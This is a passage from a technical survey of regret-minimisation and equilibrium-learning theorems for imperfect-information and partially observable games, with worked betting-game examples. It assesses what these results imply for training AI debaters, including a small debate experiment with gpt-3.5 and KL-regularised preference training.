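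Tabular learners estimate these losses by dividing by the probability that their own moves lead to a decision. To keep this divisor from becoming too small, Bai and colleagues also give a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that plays a separate episode for each step of the game. In each episode, the player follows a fixed exploration strategy up to and including that step, and her current strategy afterwards.

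Policy gradient methods, which adjust a strategy in the direction that raises its payoff, avoid such corrections for a single agent. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes it as unknown whether these methods could keep this advantage in extensive-form games and still have a convergence guarantee. The guarantee it proves applies to the best strategy produced during training, rather than the average. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proves that alternating policy gradient methods reach an epsilon-Nash equilibrium after a number of sampled games that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the natural parameters of the game. If those parameters include the number of information sets, the bound is not useful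 for games played in text, because that number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### Public beliefs as states

Redefining the state makes backward induction possible again. Suppose both players announce their strategies but not their private hands. Anyone who watches the public moves can then use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each hand is. A public belief state is the public history together with these probabilities. In the game built from these states, a move is a rule for playing every possible hand, such as "always bet when strong and bluff one time in three when weak".

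Such a state does have a value. If Alice has bet and her hand is strong with probability $p$, Bob can expect the larger of −1 from folding and $2-4p$ from calling. One step earlier, Alice chooses $q$. Averaged over her hands, Bob's expected payoff is $-q$ if she bluffs with probability at most 1/3, and $-(1-q)/2$ if she bluffs more often. She can hold him to −1/3 by choosing $q=1/3$, which is the equilibrium. The procedure still doesn't produce Bob's calling probability, because his two replies are equally good at $p=3/4$. To find the safe mixture, he has to consider what Alice could have gained with a different rule.

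The drawback is that the state space is continuous. In the betting game, the belief after a bet can be any number between 1/2 and 1. With $n$ possible hands, it takes $n-1$ numbers to describe the belief about one player. A player in Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so the belief about her takes 1,325 numbers. If her private information were a text of 100 tokens, the belief would take about $10^{470}$ numbers.

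Several bounds for Markov games do not depend on the number of states, so having infinitely many states does not by itself rule out a guarantee. But the linear theorems do not apply. In the betting game, each value of $q$ leads to a different belief after a bet, so infinitely many rules give linearly independent distributions over next states, and no finite set of features can represent them all. A general function class could still satisfy realizability and completeness over beliefs. The learner would also have to know the probabilities of chance events and both players' strategies to work out which state it is in. This is possible in self-play when the rules of the game are known, but an opponent outside the learner's control has no reason to reveal her strategy.

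### Linear rewards and composite features

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, keep the regret argument and present their work as the first step towards linear function approximation in two-player zero-sum games of this kind. They describe the game as a partially observable Markov game and assume that rewards are linear:

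$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h.$$

The difficulty is that a player cannot evaluate $\phi$ without seeing the hidden state $s$. Zhao and colleagues therefore construct composite features for each pair of an information set and a move. Linearity suggests a natural form for them. For a fixed opponent strategy $\nu$, one can average the features over the hidden positions in the information set:

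$$\phi^\nu(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}\sum_b p^\nu(s)\,\nu(b\mid s)\,\phi(s,a,b).$$

Here $p^\nu(s)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to $s$, and $\nu(b\mid s)$ is the probability that the opponent then plays $b$. The weighted reward for the move is $\phi^\nu(x,a)^\top\theta_h$.

In the betting game, let one feature stand for calling a strong hand and another for calling a weak hand, with weights $\theta=(-2,2)$. The composite feature for calling a bet is then $(1/2,\,q/2)$, and its dot product with $\theta$ is $q-1$, as before. The weights stay the same when Alice changes her strategy, so old data about them remain useful. But the feature vector changes, and Bob needs to know $q$ to compute it.

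Zhao and colleagues use these features to build what they call a fictitious least-squares loss estimator. In the ordinary estimator for linear problems, a learner who sees features $\phi$ and a loss $\ell$ estimates the weights as $\Sigma^{-1}\phi\,\ell$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under her current strategy. This estimate is correct on average. Suppose a player chooses equally often between moves with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $\Sigma$ is half the identity. If she plays the first move and loses 1, her estimate of the weights is $(2,0)$. This also gives an estimated loss of 1.2 for a third move with features $(0.6,0.8)$, which she has never played. With a separate feature for every entry, the same formula divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, as tabular learners do.

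The learner then applies follow-the-regularised-leader, an update that chooses the strategy with the lowest total estimated loss so far, plus a penalty that keeps the strategy sufficiently random. In a tree, the penalty has to be balanced between large and small branches. Fiegel and colleagues do this in the tabular case with a balanced transition, an artificial rule for moving from one information set to the next with probabilities proportional to the number of actions in each branch. If one branch contains 90 further actions and another contains 10, the artificial probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of how often real play enters each branch. Zhao and colleagues base their analysis on a new balanced transition over pairs of information sets and moves. Balancing may matter more for proofs than in practice. When Fiegel and colleagues compared tabular algorithms with and without it, all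 performed about equally well.

For large enough $T$, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\lambda\sqrt{dH^2T},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $H$ the length of the game, $T$ the number of episodes and $\lambda$ a "balance coefficient". If this holds for both players against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, about $\lambda^2dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. With 100 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^6\lambda^2$ episodes. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d\min(d,H)T}$. For these numbers, the gap between the two bounds is a factor of about $3\lambda$ in regret, or $10\lambda^2$ in episodes. They report that experiments in various environments support the algorithm's effectiveness.

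### How large the balance coefficient must be

The result therefore depends on the size of $\lambda$, which cannot always be small, even when the rewards are almost trivial. In the earlier example of $X$ rooms with $A$ slot machines each, suppose that every lever leads to a winning or a losing state. One feature, equal to 1 in winning states and 0 elsewhere, represents the reward exactly, so $d=1$ and the player has nothing to learn about rewards. But she still has to find the best lever in each room, and if she sees only her own path, her regret is at least of order $\sqrt{XAT}$ by the tabular lower bound.

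With $d=1$ and $H=2$, the upper bound is $2\lambda\sqrt T$. If the bound covers this game and this kind of feedback, $\lambda$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{XA}$, which cancels the benefit of having few features. A small $\lambda$ is possible in such games only if the learner has extra information about what follows each move.

Knowing the rules of a game is not always enough to escape the tabular bound. Suppose Bob secretly assigns a win or a loss to each of Alice's $A$ levers before she pulls one. One feature again represents her reward, and chance plays no part, but Bob's choices are as hard to predict as a slot machine's payouts. Alice also needs information about his strategy or his hidden assignments. The averages in the composite features require the same kind of information.

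A regret bound doesn't limit how much computation an algorithm needs. Tabular algorithms need to update only the path just played, because their estimated losses are zero everywhere else. A linear estimator also assigns losses to every information set whose features overlap with those on the path. The best choice at one decision depends on the estimated losses at all the decisions that follow, so a direct implementation of the leader update has to go through the whole subtree below that decision. It must also store the accumulated losses for each information set, as a table would, or recompute them from all earlier episodes.

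Good features can be learned before the game is solved. In *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pre-train low-dimensional vectors for poker information sets, then accumulate regrets and update strategies in that vector space. With the same amount of memory, exploitability fell significantly faster than with methods that sort information sets into clusters. Their analysis supports the claim that the method reduces cumulative regret. These results are encouraging evidence that poker information sets have useful low-dimensional structure, but they do not establish that rewards are linear in the vectors.

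### Observations that reveal the hidden state

A learner can fit a model of how hidden states change and what signals they produce, instead of estimating losses. This can be infeasible even for a single agent. Suppose she has to enter a code of 30 binary moves, and the hidden state records whether she has made a mistake. If every signal looks the same until the final reward, she can do little better than try about a billion codes. The problem is much easier if, after each move, a light turns red with probability 0.6 if she has made a mistake and 0.4 otherwise. She can then repeat the start of a code about 200 times to tell with high confidence whether it contains a mistake. This lets her find the code one move at a time, in about 6,000 episodes.

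Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, turn this idea into a condition on games. A game is weakly revealing if the players' joint observations contain at least a certain amount of information about the hidden state. In the betting game, Alice's view of her own hand reveals the state, even though Bob sees only her bet. Joint observations are enough because a learner in self-play controls both players and can read what each of them observes.

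Their algorithm for self-play combines maximum likelihood with optimism. The learner keeps the models under which the recorded observations are nearly as probable as under the best-fitting model. It uses optimistic payoff estimates from these models to compute an equilibrium, and the players follow that equilibrium to collect more data. If there are few players, the algorithm finds an approximate Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with a number of samples polynomial in the relevant parameters.

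This can be far better than a table. In a 10-step game where each player has two possible observations and two moves at every step, a player who remembers her own observations and moves has 699,050 information sets. If the game has two hidden states, a model of it has to describe only those two. This advantage depends on many histories leading to the same state. Qinghua Liu and colleagues show that weakly revealing games can represent every extensive-form game efficiently. But if only one history leads to each state, as in the usual tree description, the model has as many states as the tree has positions and is no smaller than a table.

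Computing time is a greater problem. A player in the 10-step example has $2^{699{,}050}$ deterministic strategies, and the algorithm must find an equilibrium among them. Qinghua Liu and colleagues note that all existing provable methods for large classes of partially observable problems take super-polynomial time, even with a single agent. They leave efficient computation to future work.

The problem is harder when the learner controls only one player. Qinghua Liu and colleagues prove that learning is hard in general if she sees only her own observations and moves. If she can also watch replays from the opponent's side after each episode, a variant of their algorithm achieves sublinear regret against the maximin policy, which has the best guaranteed payoff. In poker, she would have to see the opponent's cards after every hand, including hands the learner folded.

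### Larger model classes without private information

The theorem of Qinghua Liu and colleagues concerns finite games in which the learner estimates every transition and observation probability. *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a general class of models and assumes only realizability, meaning that the class contains the true model. Bellman completeness is unnecessary because a model predicts observations directly, so the learner can compare its predictions with the actual observations without backing up any values.

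Their method is a version of the earlier posterior sampling algorithm that draws whole models instead of value functions and weights them by how well they predict past observations. Its regret grows sublinearly with the number of episodes and depends on a version of the Eluder dimension and on how much weight the prior gives to models near the true model. The class of games includes linear mixture games, weakly revealing games and decodable games (those in which recent observations are enough to determine the state).

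Qiu and colleagues also argue that posterior sampling is more practical than optimism, because separately trained models or noisy gradient descent can approximate it. These approximations are a reason to try the method on neural networks, but the regret bound covers only sampling from the specified distribution.

Their set-up is restricted to games in which both players choose their moves from one shared history of observations and past moves. The state is hidden from both players, and neither knows anything that the other does not. In the betting game, Alice could not look at her own hand, so she could not bluff. A debate would fit this model if neither side knew the judge's mood and both received the same hints about it, but not if either side had private evidence.

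### Opponents who react to the learner's strategy

Regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight takes the opponent's past play as given, which can be misleading when the opponent adapts. Suppose Bob folds every time in the betting game and Alice responds by always bluffing, so he loses 1 per hand. He would have broken even by calling those same bets, so his ordinary regret is 1 per hand. But if he had called from the start, Alice would have stopped bluffing, and he would have lost 1/2 per hand. His best strategy was to call with probability 2/3, which would have lost 1/3 per hand.

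Policy regret compares the learner with this achievable result. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, writes $R_\infty(\pi)$ for the opponent's eventual response if the learner keeps playing $\pi$, and defines policy regret as

$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^T\Bigl[V^{\pi^*}\bigl(R_\infty(\pi^*)\bigr)-V^{\pi_t}(g_t)\Bigr],$$

where $g_t$ is the opponent's actual strategy in episode $t$. Bob's policy regret in the example is 2/3 per hand. If the opponent's response were always a best response, the benchmark would equal the value of the game, and low policy regret would mean that the learner's strategies are hard to exploit on average. Against other opponents, policy regret has no direct connection to equilibrium.

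Arora's theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the opponent reacts only to the learner's $m$ most recent policies, since an opponent who punished an early mistake forever could make low policy regret impossible. Second, the learner's own observations over a short window must reveal differences between possible worlds, which is a stronger condition than the joint one that suffices in self-play. Third, the opponent's response must change smoothly with the learner's policy as it appears from the opponent's side of the game.

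The last assumption excludes the exact best response. Alice's best response in the betting game jumps from always bluffing to never bluffing when Bob's calling probability passes 2/3. Arora's condition would allow a bluffing rate that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as Bob's calling probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a smoothness constant of 10. The theorem therefore covers opponents who smoothly approximate a best response, but not the exact best response used to define exploitability.

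The algorithm divides play into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it collects the models of the world and of the opponent that fit all past data, picks the most optimistic combination and plays the corresponding policy. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, so a million episodes take about 20 epochs if none ends early. If the data contradict the chosen model, the learner ends the epoch at once. Frequent policy changes would hurt the learner because the opponent may still be reacting to older policies.

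Arora also models the rules of the game separately from the opponent's strategy. In the betting game, one part of the model would describe what happens with each hand if Alice bets or gives up. The other part would weight these possibilities by her bluffing rate. Only the second part has to change when she changes her strategy, so data about the rules stay valid.

Policy regret is then at most of order

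$$H\sqrt{H\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in the first term. Here $\beta_T$ is the allowance for statistical error in choosing plausible models, and $d_E$ is the sum of two Eluder dimensions, one for errors about the world and one for errors about the opponent. Arora proves that any algorithm must incur policy regret of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$, even against a fixed opponent in a game whose observations reveal the state. The bounds match in $T$ and $d_E$ but not in the other quantities. With 10 steps, the leading term of the upper bound is still about $32\sqrt{\beta_T}$ times the lower bound.

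*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, by Nguyen-Tang and Arora, obtains the same $\sqrt T$ rate in large Markov games under an Eluder-type condition. The partially observable version must also keep track of histories. Its operators, which update predictions after each observation and move, act on a space that combines the hidden state with both players' complete histories. For two hidden states, 10 steps, and two observations and two moves per player, this space has about $3.9\times10^{12}$ elements. The regret bound contains $d_E$ instead of this number, but a program that stored the operators explicitly would need matrices of that size.

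$d_E$ also grows with the size of a table. In the game with $X$ rooms and $A$ levers, suppose the model class allows every possible set of winning probabilities. A learner can first try a strategy that pulls the first lever in every room, and then strategies that each switch to an untried lever in just one room. Even after fitting all the earlier results, the learner can still wrongly predict the result of each new strategy. By the definition of the Eluder dimension, $d_E$ is therefore at least $X(A-1)+1$ when $T$ is large, so it grows at least in proportion to the number of table entries.

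Unrestricted opponents have the same effect. If Alice can open a debate with any of $10^{470}$ messages, and Bob's response to each may be unrelated to his responses to the others, then each opening can produce a new surprise, so the part of $d_E$ that concerns the opponent is at least about $10^{470}$. The theorem could give a useful bound for text only with a much narrower class of opponents, such as language models that differ in a small number of unknown parameters.

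### Private evidence in a debate

A simple case shows which of the theorems' difficulties would matter in debate, although the theorems themselves do not concern it. Suppose each debater receives one of 1,000 known documents and cannot see which one the other has. A language model assigns a probability to any message it might write, so after each message the trainer can compute how likely that message would have been with each document and update the public belief by Bayes' rule. Composite features would require an average over the same 1,000 documents. The dependence on the opponent's strategy would then be manageable, requiring about 1,000 evaluations per message.

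This stops working if the private evidence can be any text, since there are about $10^{470}$ possible notes of 100 tokens. It also becomes difficult if the debaters reason privately before they speak, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues. The probability of a message given a document is then a sum over all the private reasoning that could have preceded it. A trainer can estimate beliefs by sampling some of this reasoning, but none of the theorems above covers the resulting errors.

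Even with only 1,000 documents, a linear guarantee would need a judge whose verdicts are linear in known features of the documents and transcript. It would also need a bound on $\lambda$ that does not grow with the number of transcripts, and a way to carry out the leader update over all possible messages. Zhao and colleagues' regret bound provides none of these by itself.

Weakly revealing observations help a learner infer what is hidden, but a debate trainer can already read both documents and the transcript, so only the judge is unknown to her. After fitting a model of the judge, she still has to solve the game, and the known algorithms take super-polynomial time to do that. If messages are treated as observations, the finite-game theorem also has to account for about $10^{470}$ of them. Qiu and colleagues avoid that count by using a general model class, but their result excludes private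 evidence. Arora allows both a general class and private histories, but only for one learner facing a smoothly adapting opponent, so the theorem does not produce an equilibrium.

A debater may also train against an opponent from another laboratory, without being able to control or inspect that opponent's strategy. In that case, the hardness result of Qinghua Liu and colleagues supports showing each side the other's evidence after each debate during training. Their positive theorem requires the opponent's observations and moves after each episode, and in a debate with private documents, the transcript mainly lacks the opponent's document.

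## Theorems that treat a whole strategy or answer as one move

A complete strategy has a fixed expected payoff against any given opposing strategy, whereas the value of a single move under hidden information is not fixed. One can therefore ignore the game tree, as MAMEX does in Markov games, and write any finite game as a matrix with a row for each of Alice's $N$ strategies and a column for each of Bob's.

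The standard learner for such a matrix is multiplicative weights. Alice picks each row with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, she multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with what the row would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, her regret against the best fixed row in hindsight is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If a row is a message of 100 tokens, $\ln N$ is about 1,080, so her average regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 100,000 rounds.

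The bound depends only on the logarithm of $N$ because Alice learns after each round what every row would have earned. A trainer with a copy of the judge could in principle compute these payoffs, but only by scoring $10^{470}$ messages every round.

The logarithm is also small only when a row is a single message. If Alice speaks second, a complete strategy contains a reply to each of Bob's possible openings, and the logarithm of the number of such strategies is about $10^{473}$. If we count only the strategies that a billion-weight network can represent, the logarithm is about 11 billion, and reaching the same average regret would take about $10^{12}$ rounds. The approach is therefore better suited to games in which each side gives one answer than to long exchanges.

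### What a best-response oracle saves

Training a debater against a fixed opponent is a more familiar task than scoring every message. Theorists model this training as a best-response oracle, an assumed subroutine that returns the best single strategy against a given mixture of opponent play. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) examines how much computing time such an oracle saves. In the paper's model, the learner can also look up the payoff of any pair of moves, and each lookup or oracle call takes one unit of time.

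Playing the best response to everything seen so far can fail badly. Suppose Alice has two possible answers, which would earn 1/2 and 0 in the first round. From then on, whichever answer has the higher total so far earns 0 and the other earns 1. If Alice always plays the answer with the higher total, she earns nothing after the first round, while playing either answer every time would earn her about 1/2 per round.

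Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that reaches average regret $\varepsilon$ against the best fixed move in about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ time, compared with $N/\varepsilon^2$ for multiplicative weights. It tracks the leaders, which are the moves that have at some point been best in hindsight. If there are only $L$ leaders, the algorithm can run multiplicative weights over the recent ones, with average regret of about $\sqrt{L/T}$ and almost constant time per round. If there are many, it also samples about $\sqrt N$ moves at random. One of these is likely to be among the last $\sqrt N$ leaders, so it is a good enough benchmark until few leaders remain.

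They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. In general, guaranteeing an average regret below 1/2 takes about $\sqrt N$ units of time. Approximating the equilibrium payoff of an $N\times N$ zero-sum game to within 1/4 with probability above 2/3 also takes about that long, even if both players have exact best-response oracles.

The proof for games uses a result by Aldous on local search in a landscape of $N$ positions, where the single lowest point lies at the end of a very long downhill path. Hazan and Koren turn such a landscape into a game in which a best-response query reveals only one step downhill. A searcher can shorten the walk by guessing positions at random and starting from the lowest one found. With a million positions, the lowest of 1,000 guesses is typically about the 1,000th lowest overall, which leaves at most about 1,000 steps. Making more or fewer guesses increases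 the combined number of guesses and steps. For $10^{470}$ messages, the same calculation gives about $10^{235}$ units of time.

In ordinary statistical learning, where the data come from a fixed distribution, a learner with an optimisation oracle needs far less time, proportional to only $\log N$. An opponent who adapts can repeatedly change which option has performed best so far.

### Games with infinitely many moves

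The lower bound holds for arbitrary payoff matrices, so best responses may still be enough in games with more structure. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose running time does not depend on the number of moves, which can be infinite.

Some infinite games have no equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the higher number wins, with ties going to Alice. Whatever distribution Bob commits to, Alice can name a number that beats his 99% of the time, and Bob can do the same to her. The highest payoff Alice can guarantee herself is therefore far below the lowest payoff Bob can limit her to, so the game has no minimax value. A debate with no length limit would have this structure if the judge sided with whoever cited more sources.

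The threshold dimension measures how much of this pattern a game contains. It is the largest $m$ for which one player has moves $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the other has moves $f_1,\dots,f_m$ such that $x_j$ beats $f_i$ exactly when $i\le j$. The number game has infinite threshold dimension.

The Littlestone dimension, a concept from online prediction, measures the complexity of a class of yes-or-no functions. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of questions in which every path of answers agrees with some function in the class. Equivalently, it is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one function in the class is always right. In a game where one side wins outright, each move by Bob defines a function that gives whether Alice wins with each of her moves, and vice versa. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths, each needing a different function,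 so a class of $N$ functions has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 N$.

The dimension can be much smaller than that. Suppose Bob scores 1 if he names the exact message that Alice chose, and 0 otherwise. The Littlestone dimension is 1 however many messages there are. A learner who predicts "no match" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals the message. The earlier example of a judge who accepts only one message is similar. A learner without an oracle has to search for that message, but a best-response oracle supplies it.

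The algorithm of Assos and colleagues is a version of the double-oracle method, which solves a large game by adding moves to a smaller one. Each player keeps a finite list of moves. On her turn, Alice may use any move in the game, while Bob is limited to his list. To solve this game, Bob runs multiplicative weights over his list and Alice answers each of his mixtures with a best response. She then adds the moves she used to her own list. Bob does the same against her new list. The algorithm stops once a turn changes the value of the small game by no more than about $\varepsilon$.

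In the guessing game, suppose both lists start with the same message and Alice adds one new message per turn. Each new message is missing from Bob's list, so his score falls to 0 until he adds it too. With $k$ messages on her list, Alice can limit his score to $1/k$ by choosing among them at random. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the search stops when she has ten messages, regardless of how many exist.

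For games with payoffs of 0 or 1, the general bound on the number of iterations is

$$C^{\,\mathrm{Lit}(G)/\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Lit}(G)$ is the Littlestone dimension of the game and $C$ is an unspecified constant. (Assos and colleagues also give a bound based on the threshold dimension, and versions for real-valued payoffs and for coarse correlated equilibria with more players.) If $C$ were 2, the bound for the guessing game would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ iterations, although nine are enough. They say that the algorithm often stops far sooner than the worst case.

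Nobody knows the Littlestone dimension of a real debate. If $\log_2N$ is the only available bound on it, the number of iterations becomes

$$C^{\,\log_2N/\varepsilon^2}=N^{\,\log_2C/\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $N^{100}$. That is weaker than the trivial bound of about $N$ iterations, which holds because every iteration before the last adds at least one new move. Some exponential dependence on the dimension is unavoidable, since $\sqrt N$ is exponential in $\log_2 N$. Earlier algorithms need only polynomially many iterations in the dimension, but they have to compute Littlestone dimensions at every step, which is intractable even for finite classes.

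### Adding noise to every message

The other way to get around the lower bound is to assume a more powerful subroutine, a smooth oracle, which adds a random number to each move's total payoff and returns the move with the highest sum. Xinyi Chen and colleagues point out that this is enough to run follow-the-perturbed-leader, an older method by Kalai and Vempala. Alice calls the oracle once per round and plays the move it returns. Her expected regret against the best fixed move in hindsight is then of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same as for multiplicative weights.

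In the example where the leading answer always earns 0, the two totals never differ by more than 1/2. The noise is typically of size $\sqrt{T/\ln N}$, which is about 120 after 10,000 rounds with two answers, so it decides which answer Alice plays, and she earns about 1/2 per round.

With text, the oracle needs an independent random number for every message. These numbers can't all be stored, but a program could generate each one from its message when needed. Finding the message with the best perturbed score is harder. A judge may rate two paraphrases similarly, which helps a search, but their random numbers are unrelated.

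Hazan and Koren's theorem implies that building a smooth call from best-response and payoff queries can take a very large number of them. Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs only about $\log N$ rounds to bring average regret below 1/2. If the learner could build each smooth call from a few of these queries, the total time would be far below $\sqrt N$, which contradicts the theorem. In the worst case, a smooth call over $10^{470}$ messages therefore takes about $10^{232}$ ordinary queries.

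Structure in the payoffs can reduce the computation. If payoffs are linear in $d$ known features of a message, the learner can add noise to the $d$ weights. This noise acts like one more round of past play, so an ordinary best-response oracle is enough. Hazan and Koren note that the original method depends on such a low-dimensional linear representation.

The right kind of noise also makes an explicit search unnecessary. Let $c_i$ be a step size $\eta$ times the total payoff of message $i$. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, Xinyi Chen and colleagues use the fact that message $i$ comes out on top with probability

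$$\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}.$$

These are the probabilities of multiplicative weights, so a smooth oracle samples from that distribution without listing them all. Language models sample from a distribution over all possible messages, one token at a time, but this implements the oracle only if the log-probability of each message equals $c_i$ up to a constant. The model must therefore have learned how well every message would have done against all past opponents.

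The main theorem of Xinyi Chen and colleagues also bounds internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one message with another every time she used it. If all players keep their internal regret low, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Low internal regret means little by itself when there are so many moves, because a player who chooses messages uniformly at random uses each one so rarely that replacing it would gain her almost nothing.

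The algorithm therefore treats every possible replacement, and every rule of the form "always send message $k$", as a separate move. In each round it makes about $T\log(T/\delta)$ smooth calls, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 100,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 1.5 million calls per round. It averages the resulting rules, then solves a linear program to find a strategy that the averaged rule leaves almost unchanged. Both kinds of regret are of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

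In some games, $r$ messages earn the full reward and all others earn at most $\varepsilon$. This is a rough model of a debate where only a few sentences are relevant. The algorithm's swap regret, for which a player may replace all her messages at once, is then at most about $2\varepsilon T+r\sqrt{T\ln N}$. General conversions from internal to swap regret introduce a factor of $N$ instead of $r$. This extra machinery is unnecessary for two-player zero-sum games.

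### An early test with debating models

In December 2023 and January 2024, Xinyi Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debate. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a model far weaker than current ones, as both debaters and judge. They randomly chose 100 questions from the easy part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer, with quotations as evidence.

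A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge either asked for more or voted, and gave a probability for each answer. These probabilities served as the debaters' reward. In the control setting, all three models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. One treatment added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward that each debater saw. Another let the debaters sample their text at a temperature of 0.8. The last treatment combined the two.

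Every treatment raised the share of correct verdicts, and the combination raised it most ($p=0.045$, one-tailed test against the control). The combination also reduced abstentions ($p=0.035$) and, in most rounds, produced the widest gap between the judge's probabilities for the right and wrong answers.

This is weak evidence. With 100 debates per setting, a $p$-value of 0.045 corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points if roughly half the verdicts are correct. A two-tailed test would give 0.09. With three treatments, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Some of the improvement may also come from fewer abstentions, since a judge who answers more often will be right more often even if she is no better at telling the answers apart.

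Even a clear improvement would have been weak evidence about the theorem, because none of the treatments implemented a smooth oracle. A smooth oracle perturbs the total payoff of every possible message and then picks the message with the highest perturbed total. The experiment instead perturbed one number in a debater's prompt. Sampling is closer to the theory because it is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the model's score for each token, but those scores did not measure payoffs against past opponents. The greedy control was not a best-response oracle either.

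Five rounds are also too few for the guarantee to matter. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret over five rounds cannot exceed 5, and the bound of $\sqrt{5\ln N}$ is below 5 only if there are fewer than about 150 messages. In addition, the outcome measured was the judge's accuracy, while the theorem concerns regret.

### Staying close to a reference model

Games with one answer per player have since become a common way to describe training from preferences. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. The game allows preferences to form cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors, while the usual alternative of scoring each answer on a single scale rules them out.

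Training usually also penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, such as the one it started from. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and payoffs $Q(a,b)$, the regularised game has the value

$$\mathbb E[Q(a,b)]-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})+\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

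where a small $\eta$ means strong regularisation. Alice's best response is then

$$\pi_1(a)\propto\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_2}[Q(a,b)]\bigr).$$

This distribution has the same form as the one behind the smooth oracle, except that it starts from the reference model instead of a uniform distribution over messages. Training with a KL penalty therefore approximates something like a smooth oracle, though it is not guaranteed to find the exact distribution.

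In equilibrium, each side plays this response to the other. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) notes that with a uniform reference, this equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium. It is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and an opponent not subject to the penalty may be able to exploit its strategies.

Regularisation makes learning easier because the loss grows at most with the square of the error in the payoff estimates. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that a player who does not best-respond loses $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence between her strategy and the best response, and that this divergence is at most half the squared error in the exponents. If every payoff estimate is off by at most $e$, the exponents are off by at most $\eta e$, so the loss against a fixed opponent is at most $\eta e^2/2$. With $n$ data points, $e$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the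 loss shrinks like $1/n$.

The drawback is that good answers can remain very unlikely. Suppose the reference model writes a certain message with probability $2^{-100}$, as it would if each of 100 tokens had probability 1/2. Against Bob's current strategy, this message earns 0.5 more than any other, and all the others are equally good. The table shows the effect of weakening the regularisation.

| $\eta$ | Probability that Alice sends the better message | Highest possible ratio to the reference, $e^\eta$ | Bound on the loss from payoff errors of 0.1 |
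|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-30}$ | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-26}$ | $5\times10^8$ | 0.1 |
| 139 | 0.55 | $2\times10^{60}$ | 0.7 |
| 693 | Nearly 1 | $10^{301}$ | 3.5 |

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the third column gives an upper bound on how much more often a regularised best response can use any message than the reference model does. When the recorded answers come from the reference model, the same bound applies to the coverage ratio, however many messages exist. At $\eta=1$ the bound is small, so the data cover every regularised best response well, but Alice almost never sends the better message. If the other side plays the regularised equilibrium, a player who switches to a message $a$ gains at most $\ln(1/\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a))/\eta$ in the original game. Reducing this to 0.1 for the message in the example requires $\eta=693$, where the coverage bound is too large to be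 useful. The fast rate also has no advantage at that $\eta$, because a player who picks the message with the highest estimated payoff loses at most 0.2 from the same errors, which is the better bound once $\eta$ exceeds 40.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the fast rate to games of several steps. Their method works backwards through recorded games. At each step it fits payoffs by least squares and computes the regularised equilibrium, without the usual penalty for situations that are rare in the data. For $n$ recorded games of $H$ steps, the duality gap is at most of order

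$$\frac{\eta H^5C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log|\mathcal Q|}{n}.$$

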